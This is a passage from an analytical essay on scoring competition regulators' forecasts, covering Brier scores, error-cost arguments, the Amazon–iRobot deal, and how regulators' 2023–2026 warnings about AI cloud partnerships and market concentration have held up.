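If we assume the authorities were 80% confident in each forecast, they did worse than someone who always said 50%, however we count the two doubtful cases. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and a forecaster who always says 80% has to be right more than 65% of the time to beat that.

The last column assumes 55% confidence for Phase II predictions. This may be a fairer guess, because the Competition Commission could clear a merger in Phase II even if it thought harm almost as likely as not. On that assumption, the authorities beat 0.25 in two of the three rows. The guess benefits from hindsight, because all three Phase II predictions failed. But it shows that the score depends as much on the authorities' confidence, which nobody recorded, as on what they predicted.

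Eight cases also say little about how often the authorities are right in general. Suppose that a reader starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior, and then learns that four of the eight predictions came true. The relative plausibility of each success rate *r* is now proportional to

$$r^4 (1-r)^4$$

and there is a 90% chance that the true rate lies between about 25% and 75%. If only three were correct, the range is 17% to 66%, and if five were, it is 34% to 83%. Narrowing the range to 10 points either side of 50% would take nearly 70 cases. Even these ranges are too narrow, since they treat the eight as a random sample and KPMG chose them because they looked informative.

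Carlton (2007), in *The Need to Measure the Effect of Merger Policy*, a paper published by the Justice Department's economists, proposed building a better record by having officials fill in a data sheet at the end of each investigation with their predictions about prices, entry and new products. Economists could later compare these predictions with what happened and learn, for example, how often entry occurs when officials have called it easy. A single case is of little use for this because, he points out, even if officials correctly expect a merger to have no effect on prices, other events will push prices up about half the time.

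If the authorities really were 80% sure and right half the time, they were overconfident, and research on forecasting suggests that this is common. According to Frontier Economics, the *Psychological Review* article *The Trouble With Overconfidence* found that when people give a range they are 90% sure of, it typically contains the right answer less than half the time. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that is right half the time has to be about 2.4 times as wide to be right 90% of the time. An expert who is 90% sure that prices will rise by between 2% and 6% should therefore widen the range to about −1% to 9%. That research was not about competition officials, and regulators with years of sales data may do better, although merger simulations have been too high in some cases and too low in others.

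### How often a warning is right

Readers may also want to know how much to trust a warning from a regulator's screening test. One such test is the structural presumption, which Salop's *The Evolution and Vitality of Merger Presumptions* traces to the Supreme Court case *Philadelphia National Bank*.

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that 20% of the mergers under review would be harmful, and that a screen flags 70% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 mergers, 20 are harmful, and the screen flags 14 of them. It also flags 16 of the 80 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged merger is harmful is

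$$\frac{14}{14 + 16} \approx 47\%$$

More than half the warnings are false alarms, even though the screen catches most of the harmful mergers. It misses six of them, so about 9% of the 70 mergers it lets through are harmful.

The answer depends heavily on the base rate, the share of mergers that are harmful. If only 5% were harmful, 16% of the same screen's warnings would be right, and if half were harmful, 78% would be. A screen that works well on deals that have already worried officials may therefore raise mostly false alarms when officials apply it to every merger. Someone who learns that a method "catches 70% of harmful cases" still needs to know how common harm is before deciding how much to trust a warning.

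### Predictions that change what they predict

Regulators can act on their own forecasts, which makes the forecasts harder to score. If a regulator warns that a company is about to shut out its rivals and the company drops the plan, the harm never happens and the warning looks like a false alarm. Regulators can also help make a forecast come true, as the CMA did with its forecast about Uber when it objected to Sheffield's proposed taxi rules.

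Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, uses parking to show that a clean record can be misleading. If a city punished parking beside a fire hydrant very severely, nobody would do it. Its courts would hear no cases and make no mistakes, but a doctor who could have saved a life by stopping there would drive on. If the city never enforced the rule, its courts would also make no mistakes, but parked cars would block the fire engines. Judging a policy therefore requires looking at the behavior of people who never came to court.

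A regulator's forecast is best written as a conditional, such as "if the regulator does nothing, the company will cut off its rivals within two years". If the regulator does act, the forecast should not count as right or wrong, because its condition was not met. Anyone who uses the forecast to predict what will happen also has to estimate how likely the regulator is to act.

### Amazon and iRobot

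Amazon offered $1.4 billion for iRobot, maker of the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The CMA cleared the deal in June 2023 after a preliminary investigation. It found that iRobot had a modest position in Britain and several significant rivals, and that there was no incentive to disadvantage those rivals, according to Silicon UK's *European Commission Cites Competition Concerns Over Amazon's iRobot Deal*.

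The European Commission came to the opposite view. Its *Statement by Executive Vice-President Vestager* described iRobot as one of the main suppliers of robot vacuums in Europe, notably in several member states. The Commission predicted foreclosure, reasoning that Amazon could refuse to list rival vacuums, make them less visible in its store or raise their makers' advertising costs, and that doing so would be profitable, as Fortune (2024) reported. It had also worried that iRobot's user data would strengthen Amazon's marketplace, but dropped that concern, according to Slaughter and May (2024). On 18 January 2024 it told Amazon that it intended to block the deal, and the companies abandoned it eleven days later.

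iRobot had borrowed $200 million to keep itself going during the review. In 2025 it lost money while cheaper foreign competitors, many of them Chinese, took its customers, and by the autumn its quarterly US revenue was down 33%. That December it filed for bankruptcy, according to OPB's *Roomba maker files for bankruptcy, weighed down by debt and tariffs* (2025). Its main Chinese supplier, Picea, took over and the shares became worthless, as Bloomberg Law's *Roomba Maker iRobot Files for Bankruptcy and Will Go Private* (2025) reported. It left bankruptcy as a private company in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *iRobot Investor Drops Amazon Suit Against Execs After Bankruptcy* (2026).

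The bankruptcy doesn't prove the Commission wrong, because the Commission had predicted how Amazon would treat iRobot's rivals if it owned iRobot, and it never did. The rivals' success can support either side, since it may mean that they were too strong for Amazon to shut out, or that European customers would have lost a lot if Amazon had tried. The CMA's forecast is equally untested, and both forecasts could have been right because iRobot had a stronger position in parts of the EU than in Britain.

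The bankruptcy does help answer the separate question of whether iRobot would stay independent without Amazon. Two years after the deal collapsed, iRobot belonged to Picea, which also makes competing vacuums. Even this evidence is imperfect, because the loan that burdened iRobot resulted partly from the review.

Predictions with no observable outcome should stay in a track record, marked as unknown. Suppose a regulator made ten predictions, of which four came true, two failed and four had no observable outcome. Leaving out the four unknowns gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

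Missing outcomes can also make a fair regulator look biased. In an example from Carlton, half of all proposed mergers would cut a price by $5 and half would raise it by $10. The agency's estimates are $11 too high as often as they are $11 too low, so they are right on average. It clears a merger when it expects the price to fall, so it clears half of the good mergers and half of the bad ones. Prices rise by an average of $2.50 after the mergers it clears, and a critic who sees only those mergers might conclude that the agency is too lenient.

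In this example, comparing predictions with outcomes for the cleared mergers would still make the agency look far too optimistic. It expected falls of $16 and $1 in the two kinds of merger it cleared, and the overestimates that would balance these errors are all among the mergers it blocked. Data sheets of the kind Carlton proposed would therefore need a correction for blocked mergers, like the one Bhattacharya and colleagues made in their study of consumer goods.

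### Warnings that cannot fail

Some forecasts cannot be scored because nothing could count against them. The Competition Commission, for example, claimed that small health food shops could easily enter Holland & Barrett's local markets. Few did, but KPMG noted that this was consistent with low barriers to entry. Holland & Barrett's prices rose, but that could not settle the matter either, because the chain set prices nationally for more than 500 stores and the claim concerned only 17 areas. KPMG thought the price data were better evidence of whether supermarkets were strong competitors than of whether entry was easy.

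The Commission's objections to the iRobot deal had a similar weakness. According to Slaughter and May, its preliminary view was that the deal "may restrict competition", which no outcome could have contradicted. A testable forecast might have been that within two years of the purchase, rival vacuums' share of sales on Amazon's European stores would fall by a quarter compared with their share at other retailers. The other retailers would have served as a comparison group, which would have made the test fair.

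Regulators have legitimate reasons for vague wording, since a formal objection is a step in a legal process and the law may require only that harm is possible. But a reader who cannot think of any observation that would prove a warning wrong should not raise or lower an estimate because of it. The evidence behind the warning, such as a company's internal plans, may still be informative.

### Whether uncertainty favours restraint

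If regulators' forecasts are often wrong, perhaps regulators should act less. Frank Easterbrook made the best-known argument for this in a 1984 article, *The Limits of Antitrust*. He argued that judges often cannot tell harmful business practices from useful ones, and that the law should minimise the total cost of letting harmful practices escape, condemning or discouraging useful ones, and running the legal system. He concluded that "errors on the side of excusing questionable practices are preferable" (quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics).

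Easterbrook's reason was that the two kinds of error last for different lengths of time. If a court wrongly lets a monopoly continue, the monopoly's high prices will attract new competitors, who will eventually end it. If a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, the ruling binds later cases and other companies may give up the practice too. He accepted that the "long run may be a long time coming", and saw the purpose of competition law as speeding it up.

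Baker replied that there is little reason to think new competitors usually arrive quickly enough. David Evans and Jorge Padilla, who defend the self-correction argument, had listed dominant companies that eventually lost their position, including General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox. Baker pointed out that these companies had generally dominated for decades. Dominant companies can also keep newcomers out, as Microsoft did when rival browsers and the Java programming language threatened Windows.

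He also cited a study of 81 international cartels convicted since 1990, which had lasted more than eight years on average, whereas Easterbrook had written that cartels rarely last five. Antitrust enforcement had ended 80% of the cartels in the study, so many would probably have lasted longer without it. The study could not include undiscovered cartels, which may have been shorter-lived, though Baker cites later work that generally supports using discovered cartels as a guide.

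The evidence favours Baker on how long dominance lasts. Some of it comes from economists who do not advocate stricter enforcement. Carlton, in *How to make sensible merger policies?*, found the case for a more aggressive policy weak in places, but wrote that the claim that entry will fix any problem "lacks solid evidence". Hovenkamp (2022), in *Antitrust Error Costs*, goes further. He argues that economists were already abandoning Easterbrook's picture of self-correcting markets when Easterbrook published it, and that the framework remains in use mainly because companies profit from weak enforcement. This last claim is about motives and does not bear on whether false alarms are costly.

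Wrongly blocking a merger may do more harm than it seems. *Errors in Antitrust Enforcement Matter More than You Think* argues that analysts could substantially underestimate the benefits of a good merger if they ignore existing distortions in the economy. Where prices are already well above costs, each extra unit that customers buy is worth much more than it costs to make, so a merger that lowers prices does more good than a standard calculation shows. The same logic makes a wrongly cleared merger more harmful, because it cuts sales that were already too low. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to make accurate decisions than to intervene less.

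The costs can be combined with a forecast in a simple rule. If a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, a regulator should act when the probability of harm is above

$$\frac{F}{F + M}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the CMA's test in Phase II. The threshold rises to 67% if a miss is half as bad as a false alarm, as someone who agrees with Easterbrook might think, and falls to 33% if a miss is twice as bad. In the screening example, a flagged merger had a 47% chance of being harmful, so the regulator should act on the flag only if a miss is at least 1.14 times as bad as a false alarm.

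The consequences of error affect what a regulator should do, but not how likely the harm is. Someone who thinks it would be very serious to miss a real harm has good reason to support action at 33%, but that doesn't make the harm probable. A regulator that acts at 33% will be wrong about two times in three, even if its forecasts are perfectly sound.

The choice between the two errors may be less stark than this debate suggests. Bhattacharya and colleagues estimated that if the US agencies had challenged every consumer-goods merger with an expected price rise above 2.5%, price changes after completed mergers would have been about 1.1 percentage points lower, and the agencies would have blocked almost no additional mergers that would have cut prices. However, the agencies would have had far more work.

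## Scoring what regulators have said about AI since 2023

Regulators' statements about AI fall into three types: predictions that something will happen, conditional warnings that something could happen, and descriptions of present facts. Nearly everything competition officials have said about AI developers since 2023 is a description or a conditional warning. To score a warning, a reader first has to restate it as a claim that something will happen by a given date.

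### What officials claimed

In September 2023 the CMA published its first report on foundation models, the general-purpose AI models on which other companies build products. It proposed principles for the industry and warned that a few firms could use the technology to entrench their market power. Its officials were more worried seven months later, when the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2024) described an industry "developing in ways that risk negative market outcomes" and named three risks.

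- Companies that control computing power, data or expertise may restrict access to them to protect themselves from competition.
- Powerful companies could use their existing products to steer customers towards particular AI services.
- Partnerships between major companies could reinforce or extend the market power that some of them already have.

The CMA also warned that markets could tip to one provider or a few if network effects or the advantages of having more data proved strong. It did not say how strong they would have to be, how likely any of this was, or when it might happen.

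The same paper counted more than 90 partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia. The count can rise while developers become less dependent on any one company, for example when a developer that relies on one cloud company signs up with two more. The CMA accepted that partnerships may be essential to the success of independent developers.

Other European regulators used similar language. In June 2024 France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, warned in an opinion of possible abuses by chip suppliers and voiced concern about the industry's dependence on Nvidia's software. In September 2024 a European Commission policy brief on generative AI listed barriers to entry, such as access to data, chips and computing power, and described how large companies could exploit them.

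The most detailed evidence came from the United States. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The agency had ordered all five companies to hand over internal documents. Staff described the terms of the deals and listed "areas to watch", such as the cost to a developer of switching cloud companies, but said that analyzing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

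Two commissioners objected to that list. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) called it speculation and advised people to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry's future. He also suggested that AI might be the most significant challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant. He became the FTC's chairman three days later. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) shared his objections but wrote that the report left no doubt about how much Google, Amazon and Microsoft were shaping AI markets.

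Only two statements in the table are predictions, both about Google's search engine. One is from Amit Mehta, the judge in the Justice Department's search case, and the other is from the CMA.

| Date | Who | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | CMA | A few firms could use AI to entrench their market power | Conditional warning |
| April 2024 | CMA | Six large technology companies are involved in over 90 AI partnerships | Description |
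| April 2024 | CMA | Firms could restrict inputs, steer customers and use partnerships to extend their power | Conditional warning |
| June 2024 | French authority | Chip suppliers could abuse their position | Conditional warning |
| September 2024 | European Commission | Large companies could exploit barriers to entry | Conditional warning |
| January 2025 | FTC staff | AI developers must spend much of their partners' investment on those partners' clouds | Description |
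| January 2025 | FTC staff | The partnerships could make it harder for developers to switch | Conditional warning |
| January 2025 | Ferguson | AI may be the biggest challenge yet to the dominant technology companies | Conditional, but hopeful |
| March 2025 | CMA | Microsoft influences OpenAI but does not control it | Description |
| September 2025 | Judge Mehta | AI companies will be able to compete with Google in search | Prediction |
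| October 2025 | CMA | Google's power in search will last at least five years | Prediction |

### How long exclusivity lasted

OpenAI made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. FTC staff warned that such terms could stop a developer from switching cloud providers or using several of them, even after a partnership ended.

The staff report came out on 17 January 2025. Four days later, Microsoft announced that it had given up exclusivity over OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept only a right of first refusal to supply it. Microsoft then lost its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology in an agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April 2026. According to Microsoft, its licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud company.

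OpenAI had already started to use other suppliers before the April agreement, through deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). Amazon's cloud customers could then buy OpenAI's models, and in October Google agreed to sell them too (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*). Some form of exclusivity between OpenAI and Microsoft had lasted nearly seven years.

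The warning therefore described the past accurately but failed as a forecast. A prediction in January 2025 that OpenAI would stay with one cloud company would have proved wrong within days about new computing capacity and within 15 months about sales. Microsoft still has a privileged position, however. It is OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new OpenAI products normally appear on its cloud first. It also remains a major shareholder and will receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

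A shortage of computing power probably helped end the exclusivity. The FTC staff thought that developers with few suppliers might accept restrictive terms, but they also quoted Microsoft telling investors in July 2024 that "we are constrained on AI capacity". A developer that needs more computing power than its partner can supply has a strong reason to insist on using other suppliers, and the partner has less reason to refuse.

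Pressure from regulators may also have contributed. The CMA and the FTC were both examining the partnership while Microsoft and OpenAI renegotiated it, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much this scrutiny mattered. If it did matter, it would be unfair to count the warnings as simple failures.

### Whether developers became tied to one cloud company

Anthropic is the better test of whether a developer can become locked in without an exclusive contract. According to publicly reported figures in the FTC staff report, it had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google. Staff also cited a news report that moving to Amazon's Trainium chips could make it hard for Anthropic to use other cloud companies.

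Anthropic did move heavily to those chips. In April 2026 it said it was using more than a million of them and would spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years. Amazon remained its primary cloud and training provider. But Anthropic also trains its models on Google's and Nvidia's chips, according to its announcement of a separate deal with Google and the chip company Broadcom.

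Anthropic disclosed much more when it prepared to go public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported from its prospectus that it had committed $542 billion to $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gave the minimum amounts for the three big cloud companies from a later version of the filing.

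| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | Sean |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | Sean |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Sean |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion, through 2029 | Forlini |
| Partners in Anthropic's own data centre programme | $125.2 billion in rent over five years | Forlini |

Anthropic is not tied to one cloud company. Google's minimum is less than a quarter of the total. Google's share may be higher, because The Information reported in May that Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years, but even that would be a little over a third of the total.

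Spreading the work was expensive, however. Anthropic built software that assigns jobs to different companies' chips, which took "years of significant investment" according to the prospectus, as reported by Forlini. The FTC staff had found something similar at OpenAI, whose public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the partnership began. So the staff were right that switching is costly. The costs did not lock in Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the best-funded developers in the world, but they might lock in a small developer.

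Staff also wrote that the contracts could turn developers into "long-term customers" of the cloud companies, and this happened. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon grew from $4 billion over five years to $110 billion. Sean noted that Anthropic must pay all three cloud companies whether or not it uses the capacity, but only as they deliver it. Its total commitments equal nearly 12 years of revenue at the rate of the second quarter of 2026, when it made $11.6 billion. The burden may be lighter than that because its revenue has been growing very fast.

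Anthropic has therefore gone from depending on one or two cloud companies to depending on a small group of suppliers, several of which invest in it, compete with it and buy its products. The data centre programme is meant to reduce this dependence, but Google and Amazon could provide up to $35 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure financing.

### Warnings about information, access and choice

According to the FTC staff, the partnerships gave cloud companies sensitive information about developers that might become their rivals. At least one cloud company had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. One cloud company described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Stan (2026) reports in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* that in July 2026 Microsoft began using its own models in place of OpenAI's and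 Anthropic's for some app features. This fits the staff's warning, but it does not show that Microsoft used its partners' sensitive information. The switch also gives customers one more model developer to choose from.

Forlini reported that Anthropic's prospectus lists the risk that suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn about Anthropic's business. Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over omissions, so the passage confirms that the risk is plausible but does little to show how likely it is.

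The CMA's first risk, that companies may restrict access to computing power, has not materialised for the leading developers. Google now supplies computing power to OpenAI and Anthropic, although both compete with its Gemini models. Smaller developers may have fared worse. In 2023 one cloud company wrote in an internal document, quoted by the FTC staff, that it could not serve a growing number of AI startups. Another document contained a complaint that a few large customers, who received steep discounts, were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. Under these conditions, startups could lack chips even if no one intended to shut them out. The FTC staff did not know whether the situation had improved.

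The CMA's second risk was about customers' choices. In 2024 Microsoft was the only outside cloud provider that offered OpenAI's models. Business customers of all three big American cloud companies can now choose between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, or will be able to once Google's agreement takes effect. An analyst told Fried that Gemini would have to win customers "with OpenAI sitting right next to it". He also thought the advantage would go to whoever best handled a company's data, governance and costs once every cloud had the top models. That would favour the cloud companies, and the CMA had noted in 2024 that their model marketplaces might one day let them control distribution. Consumers are different because they often use whichever assistant comes with their phone or office software.

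### A score for the warnings

The table restates six of the warnings so that each could have proved true or false by autumn 2026.

| Warning | Testable version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive terms could stop a developer from using several clouds (FTC) | OpenAI still has to rely on Microsoft's cloud alone | False |
| Chips and contracts could make switching very hard (FTC) | Anthropic has committed most of its computing budget to one company | False |
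| Contracts could create long-term customers (FTC) | Anthropic owes its cloud investors more than in 2024 | True |
| Powerful companies could steer customers' choices (CMA) | At least one big cloud company refuses to sell a leading rival's models to businesses | False |
| Companies may restrict access to computing power (CMA) | A cloud company has deliberately cut off a rival developer | Unknown |
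| Cloud companies could exploit partners' information (FTC) | A cloud company has used it to build a competing model | Unknown |

One of the four warnings with a known outcome came true. The other two outcomes are unknown, so the rate for all six could be anywhere from 17% to 50%.

The officials gave no probabilities, so the Brier score again depends on what a reader took "could" to mean. Someone who read it as an 80% chance would have scored

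$$\frac{3 \times 0.64 + 0.04}{4} = 0.49$$

on the four known outcomes, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Someone who read it as 30% would have scored 0.19. The cases are too few, and too closely related, to establish a general rate, but they do suggest that "could" in these documents should not be read as "probably".

The scores also depend on how each forecast is turned into a testable claim, especially when the person choosing the wording already knows the outcome. If the claim in the first row had been that Microsoft would still be OpenAI's primary cloud partner, it would have been scored "true". A fair test would have fixed the wording in 2024 or 2025. All four known outcomes also concern OpenAI and Anthropic, which have far more bargaining power than other independent developers.

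Ferguson was right that the FTC's study could not support forecasts about the industry, but he was wrong to suggest skipping the section on areas to watch. That section also contains evidence about chip shortages and the cost of moving between clouds, which has held up better than the section's warnings.

### What the CMA decided about the partnerships

In its April 2024 paper, the CMA promised to make more use of its merger powers to examine AI partnerships. Weil, a law firm, lists five partnerships that the CMA reviewed.

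| Partnership | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024, did not qualify | Microsoft had no material influence over Mistral |
| Microsoft and Inflection AI | September 2024, cleared | Inflection was not a strong competitor |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, did not qualify | Anthropic's UK business was too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, did not qualify | Google had no material influence over Anthropic |
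| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, did not qualify | Microsoft's influence had not become control |

In four of the five cases the CMA decided only that it had no power to review the deal. The PYMNTS headline *UK’s CMA Decides Amazon-Anthropic Partnership Won’t Lessen Competition in AI* is misleading, because the CMA never reached the question of whether the deal would lessen competition. It found that Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and that the deal did not meet a test based on the companies' share of supply. Computer Weekly quoted the CMA's Joel Bamford as saying that Google could not materially influence Anthropic's commercial policy, which is a finding about control rather than competition.

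The Microsoft and OpenAI case took longest. According to the law firm Macfarlanes, British law recognises three levels of control, from lowest to highest: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice and legal control. The CMA can review a deal when a company gains one of these or moves up from one to the next. It asked for comments in December 2023 but did not formally open its inquiry until 4 March 2025, the day before it announced the decision, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023).

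The CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 and had not gained a higher level of control since. This was partly because the partnership had changed during the review. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft for computing power, according to Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus*. The Independent's *Competition regulator will not investigate Microsoft partnership with OpenAI* reports Bamford's statement that nobody should read the decision as a "clean bill of health" on competition.

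These four decisions should not count as forecasts that the partnerships were harmless, because a regulator with no power to challenge a deal must leave it alone whether or not it is harmful. The decisions also do not show that the 2024 warnings were false alarms.

The Inflection decision did depend on a judgement about competition. Microsoft had hired Inflection's chief executive to run its consumer AI business, along with other Inflection staff, and the CMA found that Inflection was not a strong competitor to the chatbots Microsoft had developed with OpenAI. Nobody can check how Inflection would have done if it had kept its team. Microsoft has since developed models that replace some of OpenAI's, so the deal may have weakened one small developer while helping to create a larger one.

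### A judge's forecast that AI would challenge Google

Officials who warned about AI partnerships feared that large technology companies would use AI to extend their power, but Judge Mehta of the federal district court in Washington expected AI to challenge one of those companies.

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser and to ban it from paying for default placement on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he refused both requests, but he banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some of its search data with qualified competitors.

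AI was only part of his reasoning. He refused to order the sale of Chrome largely because Google had not used the browser to impose its illegal restrictions. He refused to ban payments partly because the loss of income could severely damage phone makers and browser developers. But he also found that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been for decades, with the possible exception of Microsoft, so he hoped that Google would not simply outbid them for default positions if they offered better products.

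Mehta acknowledged the limits of this forecast, remarking that gazing into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte". He found that chatbots were not yet close to replacing search engines, and said he was prepared to reconsider a ban on payments if his remedies did not substantially restore competition.

That offer makes restraint easier to justify. If a miss and a false alarm would otherwise do equal harm, and being able to act later halves the harm from a miss, the threshold for acting now rises from 50% to 67%. But the option helps much less if the court is slow to use it. The Justice Department sued in 2020 and waited nearly five years for a remedy, and Mehta did not set a date or market share for judging whether his remedy had failed.

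Critics thought Mehta had left Google's main advantage in place. Gabriel Weinberg, the chief executive of the rival search company DuckDuckGo, said the remedies would not force the changes needed. The critics could be right even if Mehta is also right about AI, because Google can still pay to be the default search engine, and a strong new competitor might struggle if most people never change the setting.

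Earlier forecasts give some reason to doubt Mehta's, because the competition with Google that the FTC's economists expected in 2012 did not materialise. Meta's experience gives his forecast more support, because TikTok eroded Meta's position with a different kind of product. Chatbots also work differently from the product they might replace, and they already had a very large number of users when he ruled. He was therefore forecasting the growth of existing competitors, which is easier than forecasting the arrival of new ones.

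In October 2025, five weeks after the ruling, the CMA took a different view of Google's future. It gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, having concluded that Google's market power was substantial and entrenched. Under a 2024 law, the CMA can impose special rules on companies with this status, but it must first assess their position over at least the next five years. The designation covers the AI-generated answers in Google's search results but, for now, not the Gemini assistant.

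The two forecasts are compatible if chatbots take some of Google's business but leave it dominant. Scoring them requires deciding whether a question typed into a chatbot counts as a search. If it does not, Google's share could stay near 90% while people take many of their questions elsewhere, and Mehta's forecast would look worse than it was. If it does, questions typed into Google's own chatbot have to count too. The judge in the Meta case faced the same difficulty in deciding whether TikTok belonged in the market.

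The early evidence favours the CMA. Google's search revenue was about 17% higher in the last three months of 2025 than a year earlier, so competition from chatbots was not yet shrinking the business. Revenue is an imperfect measure, because chatbots may first replace searches that carry little advertising. A few months is also a short test of a remedy due to last six years. Google appealed in January 2026 and the Justice Department in February. If the appeals court changes the remedy, nobody will see how well the original would have worked.

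Mehta's forecast also assumes that AI developers will keep competing with Google and with one another. Leading developers have asked for an antitrust exemption, which would let them make some agreements that are otherwise illegal between rivals. An exemption for safety research alone would probably have little effect on competition in search. One that let them coordinate prices, product releases or the use of computing power could undermine the forecast, even if the number of developers stayed the same.

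## Judging a claim that frontier AI is becoming concentrated

The CMA gave no market share, date or probability when it warned in 2024 that AI markets could tip to one provider or a few, so readers have to choose their own before they can judge the warning.

### A version that could fail

One testable version of the claim is that, during 2028, three developers will together receive at least 75% of what businesses worldwide spend on AI models through APIs. An API (application programming interface) lets a company's own software send requests to a model. Three firms with a combined 75% of a market add at least 3 × 25² = 1,875 to its HHI, with the minimum when each has 25%. So if the claim comes true, the 2023 US guidelines would call the market highly concentrated.

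The claim does not specify which three developers, so it could come true even if all of today's leaders lost their places. Judging it also requires a rule for open-weight models, because many companies can sell access to the same model. The simplest rule is to credit all spending on a model to the developer that trained it.

### Four ways to measure a share

The claim is based on spending, but *Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) considers four measures, each with its own bias: revenue, token volume, downloads and web traffic. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that models read and write.

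- Revenue shows what customers pay, but a company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines may pay the developer nothing.
- Token volume shows how much people use a model, but it gives a token from a cheap model the same weight as one that costs ten times as much.
- Downloads cover only open-weight models, and a single download may serve one hobbyist or a million customers.
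- Web traffic shows which chatbot sites people visit, but leaves out software that uses a model through an API.

Thomas, a law professor at Tübingen, finds that comparable figures covering the whole market are difficult to get. He argues that without them, regulators cannot define the market, calculate shares and assess market power as separate steps, and have to study directly how much the developers constrain one another. He calls for more research, especially surveys. The structural presumption is hard to use in such cases because it starts from market shares.

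### The HHI on different measures

The best-known figures for businesses' API spending come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in the results because it invests in Anthropic. The report gives Anthropic 55% of this spending, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. These three shares contribute 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067 to the HHI. All the other developers share the remaining 5%, which can add at most 5² = 25, so their individual shares hardly affect the total.

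Revenue figures from the research organisation Epoch AI also show two firms far ahead. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put Anthropic's annual rate of revenue at $65 billion by the end of July and OpenAI's at over $40 billion. No other company that mainly develops models had reached $1 billion when last estimated. If the market included only these companies, the HHI would be about 5,000. However, You and Bye also cite estimates of $175 billion to $200 billion for the whole generative AI industry, which includes companies like Google. Anthropic's share of that total would be 33% to 37% and OpenAI's 20% to 23%. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is also smaller than it looks, because Anthropic reports the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI reports only its cut.

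The most detailed token data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers to hundreds of models. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the ten most used models handled 631 trillion tokens in the thirty days to 7 December 2026, and two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek accounted for 388 trillion of them. The HHI by developer is about 4,050 if only those ten models are counted. But the platform's weekly totals suggest that all its models handled roughly 900 trillion tokens, which would put DeepSeek's share at about 43% and the HHI at about 2,000.

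OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) estimates that it handled about 2% of the world's tokens in the spring of 2026, out of a total of 5 to 7 quadrillion a month. Google reported 3.2 quadrillion a month, which would be 46% to 64% of that total, although its figure probably includes the AI features in its own products.

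Two other measures give lower figures. Digidai's blog post *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026) quotes download shares from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. Marshall's *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (2026) reports which company's platform each of 162 businesses mainly uses to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks.

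| Measure | Date | Largest shares | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses' API spending (Menlo Ventures, investor) | 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | about 4,070 |
| Revenue, specialist developers only (You and Bye) | August 2026 | Anthropic about 60%, OpenAI about 37% | about 5,000 |
| Revenue, all generative AI (You and Bye) | August 2026 | Anthropic 33–37%, OpenAI 20–23% | at least 1,460 |
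| Tokens on OpenRouter | to 7 December 2026 | DeepSeek about 43% | about 2,000 |
| Tokens worldwide (Borri and colleagues) | spring 2026 | Google 46–64% | at least 2,090 |
| Main agent platform (Marshall) | August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | at least 1,770 |
| Downloads of open-weight models (Digidai) | late 2025 | Meta 23%, Alibaba 20% | at least 1,000 |

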